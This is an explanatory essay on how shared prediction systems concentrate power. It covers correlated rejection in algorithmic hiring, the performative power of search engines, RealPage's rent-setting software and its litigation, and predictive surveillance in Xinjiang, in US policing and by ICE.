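Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers in that role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications score below 0.5. The researchers count this as a rejection because employers received about 2,400 applications per position and were unlikely to consider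 applicants who weren't recommended, although the data don't show whom they hired.

The employers mostly used different models. Only 42 models served more than one company, and very few applicants encountered the same model at two employers. But all the models came from one vendor, pymetrics, and relied on largely the same games. Pymetrics also reused a person's results for 330 days.

Systemic rejection means being turned down by every decision-maker a person applies to. It happened to 10% of the people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4% is about 20 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people.

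Some people would be unlucky every time even if the decisions were independent. To estimate how many, the researchers worked out how often k different, randomly chosen applicants would all fail if each applied to one of the k positions. If the positions reject shares r₁, r₂, …, r_k of their applicants, that chance is

r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

which they averaged over the sets of positions that people really applied to. The observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain. As a rough guide, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of people would fail at all four positions and about 0.02% at all ten.

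The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through models for jobs they had never applied for. None of the 939 people with usable results failed all 495 models, and the least successful passed 52. But ten models chosen at random from the 495 would all reject that person about a third of the time.

A more realistic simulation limited each person to models that had also screened other applicants for the same jobs. It then took 25 applications per person to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. A recommendation from a model only moved an applicant on to a human recruiter.

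The study also found racial disparities that were not visible in the vendor's overall figures. US regulators look for "adverse impact", which usually means that a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so every group passed the four-fifths test.

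However, pooling results across jobs can hide large differences. If one job accepts 80% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and an equally popular job does the reverse, both groups have a combined rate of 60%. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants.

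About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The finding also doesn't show that sharing a vendor caused the disparities, because an employer with its own model could produce the same ones. Pooling data across employers hid these disparities, so auditors who pool data can miss similar ones. The sample audit in New York City's official guidance on its hiring-algorithm law appears to pool data this way.

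### Weak applicants or a shared mistake

The chance baseline is calculated as if every applicant were equally likely to pass, but applicants differ. Suppose half of all applicants pass 80% of screenings, the other half pass 20%, and every employer decides independently. The average pass rate is 50%, which gives a baseline of about 0.1% of people failing ten times in a row. The actual share would be about 5.4%, nearly all of them from the weaker half. Systemic rejection can therefore be far above the baseline even when employers share no algorithm.

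Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. To support their baseline, they used an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection in that experiment closely matched the baseline, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from screening by a single vendor.

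The match with the baseline could reflect how similar the invented applicants were rather than how independently the employers decided. Kline's team designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so few were weak enough for every employer to reject.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) encountered the same difficulty with AI models in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They measured how often 72 language models agreed on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they accounted only for each model's overall accuracy, they found much more agreement than expected. Most of this excess disappeared once they also accounted for some questions being harder than others, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected.

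But that adjustment can hide a real monoculture. In a second test, the researchers trained 57 models to predict whether people earned over $50,000. Forty of the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the analysis included only the forests, their excess agreement vanished, because any case they all got wrong looked hard. The excess agreement reappeared when the researchers added other kinds of model.

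The same could happen in hiring. If researchers estimated applicants' quality from pymetrics scores, anyone whom all the models wrongly rejected would look like a weak applicant. To identify these mistakes, researchers would need outside evidence, such as how well people with low scores did in jobs they got elsewhere. Without that evidence, the study shows that some people fail everywhere, but not how many of them would have passed if their employers had used different vendors.

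### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan raise a more basic objection, which would stand even if the shared algorithm caused all the extra rejections. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem.) Firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, so sharing a model changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. Suppose ten firms with one vacancy each share a ranking of twelve people. The first firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on, until two people are left without a job. If the firms used ten different rankings, two people would still be left without a job.

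Their smallest example has two firms and three candidates, A, B and C. Each firm hires one person, and Firm 1 chooses first. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C misses out in the two that put C last (ABC and BAC). If they rank separately, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations, and C misses out in two kinds of case:

- Firm 1 ranks A first (two orders) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three orders), which makes six combinations.
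- Firm 1 ranks B first (two orders) and Firm 2 ranks A above C (three orders), which makes six more.

With separate rankings, C gets nothing in 12 of the 36 combinations. If all rankings are equally likely, C's risk is one third whether the firms share a ranking or not, and everyone else's risk is the same. Both firms put C last in only 4 of the 36 combinations, but C can also get nothing when second on both lists, if A is first on one and B is first on the other.

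The argument also applies to groups. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one algorithm is sure to shut out a whole group, while using separate ones may not. If no algorithm is that biased, only separate algorithms could shut out a whole group, through bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan see no obvious reason to think either case is more realistic. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when one algorithm determines the results.

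However, sharing a model can disadvantage a group even if no algorithm is biased against it. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) concludes that inequality between groups may increase when employers' rankings are more correlated for one group than for another. Suppose two firms each approve half of each group. They approve the same people in the first group but decide independently about the second. Half of the first group gets at least one approval, compared with three quarters of the second. When jobs are limited, the second group has an advantage that neither firm intended.

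In the hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues count people who fail every screening, while Hedden and Raghavan, in their reply, count people who end up without a job. Pymetrics recommends anyone who scores above 0.5 rather than a fixed number of applicants, so a shared vendor can cause more people to fail every screening without changing total employment. Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing a screening is usually of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. That is a fair point about total employment, but someone who fails ten screenings may still have a much longer search while somebody else takes the work.

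The reply depends on the number of openings staying the same. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the number might fall if firms all chase the same candidates and some searches fail, a problem that Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) study in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*. They think loans and college places work roughly like jobs, but they leave open whether medicine and criminal justice do. Welfare benefits and bank accounts are harder cases. If every bank used the same faulty fraud check, they could all refuse the same honest customer without anyone else getting an account in that customer's place.

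A shared model might also exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm updates its rankings as people gain experience. But pymetrics kept using the same game results for most of a year, which gave rejected applicants little chance to improve. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that separate rankings can leave someone stuck. Suppose two firms each hire their top choice, and one ranks three people ABC while the other ranks them CBA. B gets no job, and still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

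### What a shared model fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each firm's score for a candidate is the candidate's true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent and very large ones are rare enough, firms that score candidates separately come ever closer to hiring only the best as the number of firms grows. If the firms share a score, they all make the same error about each candidate, so adding firms doesn't help. Successful applicants may still prefer a shared score, because every firm makes them an offer and they can choose their favourite.

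A shared model can also stop learning too early. An employer whose model underrates one college's graduates never hires any, so it never discovers the mistake. If every firm shares that model, nobody discovers it, whereas if the firms kept separate records, some would probably get better results from the same graduates and keep hiring them.

Hedden and Raghavan proved a version of this for repeated choices between two options of unknown quality. Given enough time, separate groups that always choose whatever looks best are more likely to reveal the better option than one group that shares all its results. Hiring is somewhat different, because firms can't all hire the same person and so have to try some lower-ranked people. In simulations that allowed for this, separate models still did better than a shared one.

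One proposed remedy is to combine the separate models into one, for instance by averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the combined model produced the best hires. Separate models did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared model did worse. Averaging helps because it reduces the variance of the errors. Each firm's error had a variance of 0.25, so averaging ten scores with independent errors would reduce it to 0.025. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would fall only to about 0.09. Combining models therefore helps least when the firms already use similar software.

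Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining them may also be impractical, since someone would have to collect every firm's assessment of every applicant. They expect competition to help, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom its rivals overlook. That will sometimes work, but in Ana's case a firm that went back to its own staff alone would do worse, even though both firms would gain if they went back together. A combined model would also still be a single system, so one outage could stop hiring at every firm that used it.

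A vendor could instead train several models on the same data and give each client a different one. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show that this works when mistakes come from random choices made during training, such as a model's starting values. If 20% of training runs on a typical dataset produce a model that rejects a good applicant, three independent runs on that dataset would all produce models that reject the applicant only 0.8% of the time.

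Building several models doesn't help when the mistake comes from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, and the training data contain 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that none of them has that background. If none does, every model trained on the data may reject such applicants. With 5,000 people in the data, the chance that none has it drops to about 0.7%. But if employers have always turned these applicants away, even a much larger set of hiring records won't show how well the applicants would have done.

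## How control over predictions becomes economic and political power

A hiring vendor with more clients collects data on more applicants, including unusual ones that a smaller vendor may never see. If the extra data improve its predictions, it may win more clients and collect still more data. The same feedback loop could make a search engine or a video feed so much better than its rivals that users have no good alternative. The company could then change users' behavior as well as predict it.

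### Where the data loop weakens

Suppose someone types a query into a search engine, skips the first two results and clicks the third. If enough people do the same, the search engine moves that result up. The next person finds the answer sooner and has slightly more reason to come back.

Each extra user adds less than the one before, however. In many statistical problems, the error caused by having too little data falls with the square root of the number of records, n:

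error = b + c/√n

Here b is the error that remains however much data of the same kind a company collects. If b is 5% and c is 10, the error is 15% with 10,000 records, 6% with a million and 5.1% with 100 million. A company with a hundred times as much data as its rival therefore has a large advantage if the rival has 10,000 records, but a small one if the rival has a million.

Patrick Bajari and colleagues found in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019) that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved the longer it had been on sale, but by less and less. Data on more products in the same category made little difference. Search is harder for small companies because many queries are rare, and even a company with billions of searches can have few records of any one rare query. Tobias Klein and colleagues found in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*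 (2022) that a small search engine fell behind Google mainly on less popular queries.

Rivals can also break the loop with a better product. TikTok reached a billion monthly users by 2021, although YouTube and Facebook had years more data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let a newcomer start with a capable general model. They don't include a company's private records of its customers' behavior, so they are least helpful for predictions that depend heavily on those records. Regulators can also make a dominant company share its data. In September 2025 a US judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data. Google appealed the ruling.

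The loop is therefore real but often limited, and a company with a large store of data doesn't necessarily have power over anyone. Whether it does depends on what people would do if the company changed its algorithm.

### Measuring the power to change behaviour

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, expressed a firm's performative power, the largest average change it can cause in participants' data, as a formula:

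P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over all N participants. z(u) is participant u's data now, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm switched to algorithm f, and dist is the distance between the two. E is the expected value, and the maximum is over every algorithm the firm could choose.

Suppose four people make ten-minute videos for a platform. When the platform starts favouring long videos, two of them switch to 20 minutes, one switches to 14 and one changes nothing. The average change is (10 + 10 + 4 + 0)/4 = 6 minutes. If no other change to the algorithm would have a larger effect, the platform's performative power over video length is 6 minutes. An investigator could measure changes in viewers' watching time instead. Neither measurement requires knowing the platform's prices, costs or competitors.

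Hardt and colleagues proved that if a firm has low performative power, and small changes in the data cause only small changes in the loss, it can do almost as well by learning from existing data as by steering. Such a firm resembles a small wheat farmer, who has to accept the market price.

They then studied a simple market in which a firm accepts or rejects people, who can change their own data at a cost to get accepted. A person will spend at most the value of being accepted minus the value of their best alternative. If a recommendation is worth $100 to a video-maker and her best alternative is worth $40, she will spend up to $60 on changing her videos. If a free alternative were worth $100 to her, she would spend nothing. A monopoly maximises performative power because people who need its service have no good alternative.

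Personalisation raises performative power further. Suppose three applicants have scores of 20, 50 and 80, and each would work hard enough to gain 10 points if that secured acceptance. A single cut-off of 60 affects only the middle applicant, because the top one has already passed and the bottom one is too far below. The average gain is 3.3 points, the most any single cut-off can produce. With personal cut-offs of 30, 60 and 90, all three applicants gain 10 points.

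Competition can reduce performative power to zero. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, participants go to whichever treats them better. Each firm undercuts the other until both use the lowest cut-off at which they don't lose money. If one then raises its cut-off, people switch to the other firm instead of changing their data, and neither can lower its cut-off without losing money.

This result depends on people being able to switch firms without losing anything, which is rarely true of social media, where they would leave behind their friends and followers. It also depends on the firms acting separately. In a related model in which many firms divide the users equally, Hardt and colleagues showed that each firm has little performative power, but that if the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly.

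### What moving a search result does

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search. They built a browser extension that took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange search pages before users saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. The 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024, 98.9% of them on Google.

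Google's first result received 43% of clicks when it kept its place. Moving it down one place reduced its share to 24%, a loss of 44%, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, the combination of advertisements, boxes and a drop of one place reduced its clicks by 66%. This figure is less certain because such pages accounted for only 3.2% of clicks.

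Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so Google's click records would tend to support almost any order Google chose, much as patrol records support the choice of where to patrol. Google's ranking still contained information, since its own first choice drew more clicks in the top position than the other results did when moved there.

The researchers designed the experiment around an EU competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites and giving its own service prominent boxes, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a rough estimate of Google's power over such a rival. Suppose 80% of the rival's visits come from Google, 70% of those come while it ranks in the top two, and a demotion costs it 0.8 × 0.66, or about 53%, of those clicks.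 Google then controls

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the rival's traffic. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so they may not be typical. The experiment also can't show how long users would put up with worse results. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a similar experiment on Bing, which came up in the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because the results became noticeably worse. A dominant search engine can probably move a lot of traffic between similar websites, but it would risk losing users if it hid the pages they wanted.

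Controlling what people click on is a weaker power than controlling what they believe. A search engine could demote a newspaper that criticised it, reducing the paper's readership and advertising. This might not change voters' minds, since even large changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds had no significant effect on users' political attitudes.

### Rent-setting software

A landlord who competes with many others has little power over rents in a city. RealPage, a Texas software company, faces lawsuits for allegedly helping landlords coordinate rents. Its software recommends a rent for each available apartment every day, and landlords don't have to accept it. Landlords supply data such as rents and occupancy, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. Renters allege that each landlord's recommendations also drew on its competitors' private data.

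A made-up example shows how this could raise rents. Two landlords each rent out 180 apartments at $1,500 a month, and their costs are fixed. For every $100 one landlord adds to the rent, 12 of its tenants leave, and 2 of those move to the other landlord.

| | Rent | Apartments let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither raises the rent | $1,500 | 180 | $270,000 |
| Only this landlord raises it | $1,650 | 162 | $267,300 |
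| Both raise it | $1,650 | 165 each | **$272,250 each** |

Neither landlord gains by raising the rent alone, but both gain if they raise it together, even though each then has 15 more empty apartments. Normally they would need an illegal agreement to do this. A shared program could recommend $1,650 to both without any contact between them. Even if the program didn't aim for the best joint rent, it could use each landlord's private data to predict that the other wouldn't undercut a higher rent.

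RealPage denies that its software did this. Its lawyer argues in The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025) that the private data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because they included the rents people actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents. This is possible, since a landlord who sees only advertised rents may ask too much and leave apartments empty.

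In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found some evidence that pricing software helps landlords respond to demand and some that it helps them coordinate rents. Buildings that used the software raised rents more in good times but also cut them more in bad times, as you would expect if it simply predicted demand well. But rents also fit coordination better than independent pricing, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month per apartment. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher cost, about $70 a month in apartments whose landlords used such software.

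IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that renters' settlements with landlords divide the money using estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a monthly rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195. No court has ruled on whether the overcharges happened. All these estimates depend on what rents would have been without the software, which nobody can observe directly.

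### The lawsuits and the new laws

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 and agreed to settle in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. It may no longer use current private data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models must be at least a year old. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement by 19 May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

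North Carolina's case was still active at that point, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The state's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage's software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. In September 2026, the District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million.

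In the renters' class action, 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay $359.9 million while denying wrongdoing. A Tennessee judge gave the settlements final approval on 15 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK, about $222 million will remain for a class of millions of renters after lawyers' fees and other deductions, but before administration costs. The claims against RealPage itself continue.

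The rule requiring year-old data should make it harder for the software to track competitors' current rents, but it may not prevent coordination altogether. In the example, a model could learn from last year's records that both landlords earn more at $1,650 and recommend that rent to each of them this year. Whether the rule works therefore depends on what the software is designed to optimize as well as on how old its data are.

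State laws go further in some respects. New York's law, signed in October 2025, targets software that combines several landlords' data and recommends rents to them. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry and forbids coercing a business into adopting a recommended price. Some cities, including Philadelphia and Seattle, have their own rules.

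### Whether predictions are commands

A recommended rent is partly a prediction of what a tenant will pay. The prediction comes true if landlords charge that rent and tenants have no cheaper choice. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, believes many predictions about people work like this. In her book *Prophecy* (2026), she argues that predictions are "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge".

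She sets out the main steps in an essay for The Economist, *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* (2026). A prediction about a person is at best an educated guess, because people can defy the odds. It sounds like a description but is closer to an implicit command, and acting on it is a form of obedience. If a lender refuses someone credit because of a forecast that they will be poor, the refusal may make them poorer. The people who make such predictions gain power over others while appearing only to report facts, which makes their decisions hard to contest.

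Véliz compares today's predictive systems with ancient oracles. Roman authorities banned prophecies about the emperor's death because they tended to lead to emperors being murdered. She applies the same reasoning to technology executives who forecast that everyone will soon use their products. If enough businesses believe the forecast and buy the products, it comes true.

*The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026) advises readers to ask who benefits from a prediction, including warnings that AI could destroy humanity. If someone benefits from such a warning, readers have a sensible reason to look harder at the evidence, but the benefit doesn't settle whether the warning is right. An executive may also profit from saying that a product is safe.

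Some predictions help the person they are about, which is a problem for Véliz's theory. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates. A prediction that a student might fail prompted advisers to act, so it worked somewhat like a command, but the student benefited and the university wanted the prediction to be wrong. Véliz may therefore be right that predictions direct behaviour but wrong that they mainly serve whoever makes them.

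Suppose a model gives a borrower a 30% chance of default. A lender can use that prediction to refuse a loan, and a debt adviser can use the same prediction to offer help before the borrower misses a payment. Much of the power therefore belongs to whoever decides how to act on the prediction. Véliz could reply that the companies paying for predictions usually make that decision, and that lenders and landlords buy more predictions than debt advisers do. This seems right, but it is a criticism of who controls prediction, which is a weaker claim than a criticism of prediction itself.

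Martin Cohen's review in The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), also disputes her claim that there are no facts about the future, on the grounds that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. This does little to weaken her argument, because a lender who refuses someone credit can make them poorer whether or not the forecast was a fact when the lender made it. Cohen is more persuasive when he objects to her advice to care less about the future and worldly power, because conservationists and people trying to stop a war need to think about possible futures and have some influence over them.

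*¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026), a review in El Español, calls Véliz's leap from oracles to modern data science ambitious and debatable, and notes that she applauds the progress statistics brought. Weather forecasting and epidemiology depend on statistics. A weather service can count its wrong forecasts, which was hard to do with an oracle because its vague answers could fit almost any outcome. Véliz's comparison is strongest when nobody finds out whether a prediction was wrong, as when an employer rejects an applicant who was predicted to do badly.

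Véliz also writes that society has "no rules" for prediction, which is too strong. EU law limits credit scoring that largely determines a bank's decision, and the new rent laws restrict one kind of shared prediction. But these rules cover only particular uses, and in many others a company can still score people without telling them.

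## How prediction drives surveillance and strengthens political control

Governments predict people's behaviour for some of the same reasons that lenders do, but governments can also force people to hand over data and arrest them based on the predictions. There is fairly good evidence that prediction helps governments suppress protest. The argument that it could keep a dictatorship in power forever is much more speculative.

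### Why one database is never enough

An extra source of data can't make the best possible prediction worse, because a model can always ignore it. If y is the outcome, X is the data an agency already has and Z is a new source, then

E[Var(y | X, Z)] ≤ E[Var(y | X)]

On average, using two data sources never leaves more uncertainty than using only one of them. An agency therefore always has a technical reason to ask for another database. The added data may improve predictions only slightly, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, but the agency gets that improvement while other people lose privacy.

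Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. A clinic needs a patient's address to send letters, and an immigration agency can use the same address to find the patient. Copying an existing database is far cheaper than collecting the data again.

Keeping a trait private gives people only limited protection. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied about 58,000 Facebook users who had shared their "likes". Given one gay man and one straight man, its model picked out the gay man 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups. The model learned the pattern from people who disclosed their sexuality and could then apply it to people who hadn't. A search of a whole population would also flag many straight men, but a government that persecutes gay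 people may accept those errors.

Once officials flag someone, they tend to watch that person more closely. Suppose two people each break minor rules 10 times a year, but only one has been flagged. If police notice 50% of the flagged person's violations and 5% of the other's, the flagged person gets about five entries a year in police records and the other gets one every two years. A model trained on those records would rate the flagged person as ten times the risk, although the two behave identically. Predictive patrols distort records about places in the same way, but a flag on a person follows them when they move.

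### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to decide whom to investigate. The best account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the mobile app that officials use with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it.

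The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials add details from home visits and street stops, including people's height, blood type, car colour and religious practice. The platform then sends officers "investigative missions", instructions to look into a named person, vehicle or event.

The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. Some are broad enough to cover almost anyone, such as people who seldom use their front door or whose household uses an "abnormal" amount of electricity. Others make it risky to avoid surveillance, because they include people who have stopped using a smartphone and households whose electricity meter number is missing from the records. Two more types are based on earlier suspicion: people who have been through "political education" and people linked to someone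 the authorities are already watching.

A mission also produces more data. Officers may have to record a suspect's bank account, relatives' names and phone numbers, and use of any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp. The relatives can then become suspects because of their link to the original suspect.

The consequences range from limits on travel to detention. Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to one million people in political education camps. The platform helped select people for detention, but the government had already chosen to detain people on a huge scale for lawful behaviour, and it could have carried out the same policy more slowly with a paper list.

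The code suggests that the platform was cruder than Chinese authorities implied when they claimed that their "sophisticated" systems targeted terrorists "with precision". Much of it seemed to run on simple rules, such as one telling officers to investigate if a car's driver is not its registered owner. Human Rights Watch never gained access to the central system, so it couldn't tell how much the platform also relied on more advanced analysis. The evidence is from 2017 to 2019, and the platform may work differently now.

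### Police lists in democracies

Police in democracies have also scored individuals. Chicago's Strategic Subject List used arrest and other police records to estimate who was likely to be involved in a shooting, and it eventually covered almost 400,000 people. In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood found that the 426 people on an early version were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers thought police may have used the list to find suspects after shootings. The city stopped using the list in 2019.

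The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had listed nearly 1,000 people over five years as likely offenders, partly by giving them points for past arrests. Deputies visited their homes repeatedly and wrote citations for things like overgrown grass and missing house numbers on mailboxes. The visits added new entries about these families to the office's records, while nobody was inspecting their neighbours' lawns. In 2024, the office settled a lawsuit and admitted that it had violated people's constitutional rights.

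The Markup compared 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with later crime reports. Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. That rate could still be better than chance for a small area and a short shift, but it is far from what most people would understand by "predicting crime".

Unlike in Xinjiang, journalists, researchers and judges could examine these programmes, and two of them ended. But that took years, and the people on the lists had little protection in the meantime.

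### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. In April 2025, TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations* reported that ICE had awarded the data-analysis company Palantir a contract worth almost $30 million. One purpose of the contract was "targeting and enforcement prioritization".

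Palantir also developed a tool called ELITE for the agency. The tool shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. That report draws on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony. Some addresses come from the US health department. Fortune (2026) says the data include records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2025, EFF, a digital rights group, asked a judge to block the use of Medicaid data for deportations.

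La Opinión's *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (2026) reports that ELITE's user guide names about a dozen data sources, which cover citizens as well as immigrants. The guide also lists integrating new data sources as one of the tool's main functions, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) compares the testimony about ELITE with official descriptions, which make the tool sound much more modest. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, says the tool produces "normalized address data" and isn't supposed to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions. That description keeps it out of the "high impact" category of AI, which has stricter oversight. But reporting and sworn testimony indicate that officers also use it to find "target rich" areas, where many people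 with some immigration history may live. Agents who go to these areas will also meet many people who were never targets.

Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information on how accurate the tool's scores are or how people review its results. The scores could be tested by checking whether about 80% of the addresses scored at 80% are correct. Even if they are, about one in five visits to those addresses would be to the wrong home.

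Federal law requires the government to publish a privacy assessment for systems like ELITE. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published one for ELITE. La Opinión adds that the department's website links instead to a 2019 assessment of a different database.

A separate Palantir system shows how a record can lead to further monitoring. In January 2026, an agent in Maine created records on eight people who had observed immigration arrests, because he believed they might threaten officers. The government has acknowledged that the record on one of them, Carlyn Williams, led to a border stop that March, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. Williams says that she and her spouse faced extra screening. A border stop creates its own record,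 which the next officer may take as another reason for suspicion.

ICE has also collected voter records. By late May 2026, its investigators had taken in about 50.6 million from the Justice Department and received another 48.4 million from other sources, according to Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*. Investigators prepared some of the data for possible use in ELITE. The documents show that ICE planned to reuse election records for deportation, but they don't show that voter data was integrated into ELITE, and Palantir says it "has never been integrated" into the tool. They also report over 2,000 leads in 2025 and 68 cases presented for prosecution, but no overall conviction figures.

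### Whether it suppresses protest

It is hard to tell whether surveillance prevents protests because police buy more of it where they expect unrest. Cities with more surveillance might therefore have more protests even if it prevents some. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses the weather to address this problem.

A study of China's use of facial recognition, which estimates who someone is, combined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of protests, demands and threats drawn from media reports. ScienceBlog reports 9,267 such events between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a county and a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

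To test whether the purchases worked, they estimated how far weather raises the risk of unrest. Thunder, for example, can affect whether people gather on a day when there are protests elsewhere in the country. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI. Leaving out small terms, the result was

unrest = 0.92W − 0.23(W × A)

where W is how much the weather favours unrest and A is the stock of police AI, both in standard deviations from the average. With an average stock, a one-unit rise in W increases unrest by 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it increases unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Adding surveillance cameras to the AI cut the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no measurable difference.

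This is better evidence than a simple comparison of cities, and AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies had no such effect. But the police purchases, unlike the weather, weren't random, so something else about those police forces could still explain part of the result. The basic estimate is also statistically weak, though adjusting for population makes it firmer. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

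They also found that police contracts helped the firms that won them. Within two years of winning a contract after local unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, including commercial ones. Its chance of starting to export tripled.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 international surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. US exports had no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and these purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their elections.

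The timing is consistent with governments buying the technology to keep control, but it can't show that the technology damaged the elections, because a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and rig the vote in the same year. Mature democracies also bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 deals compared with 8.5. The data cover deals that companies or the media made public, and Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5% of them.

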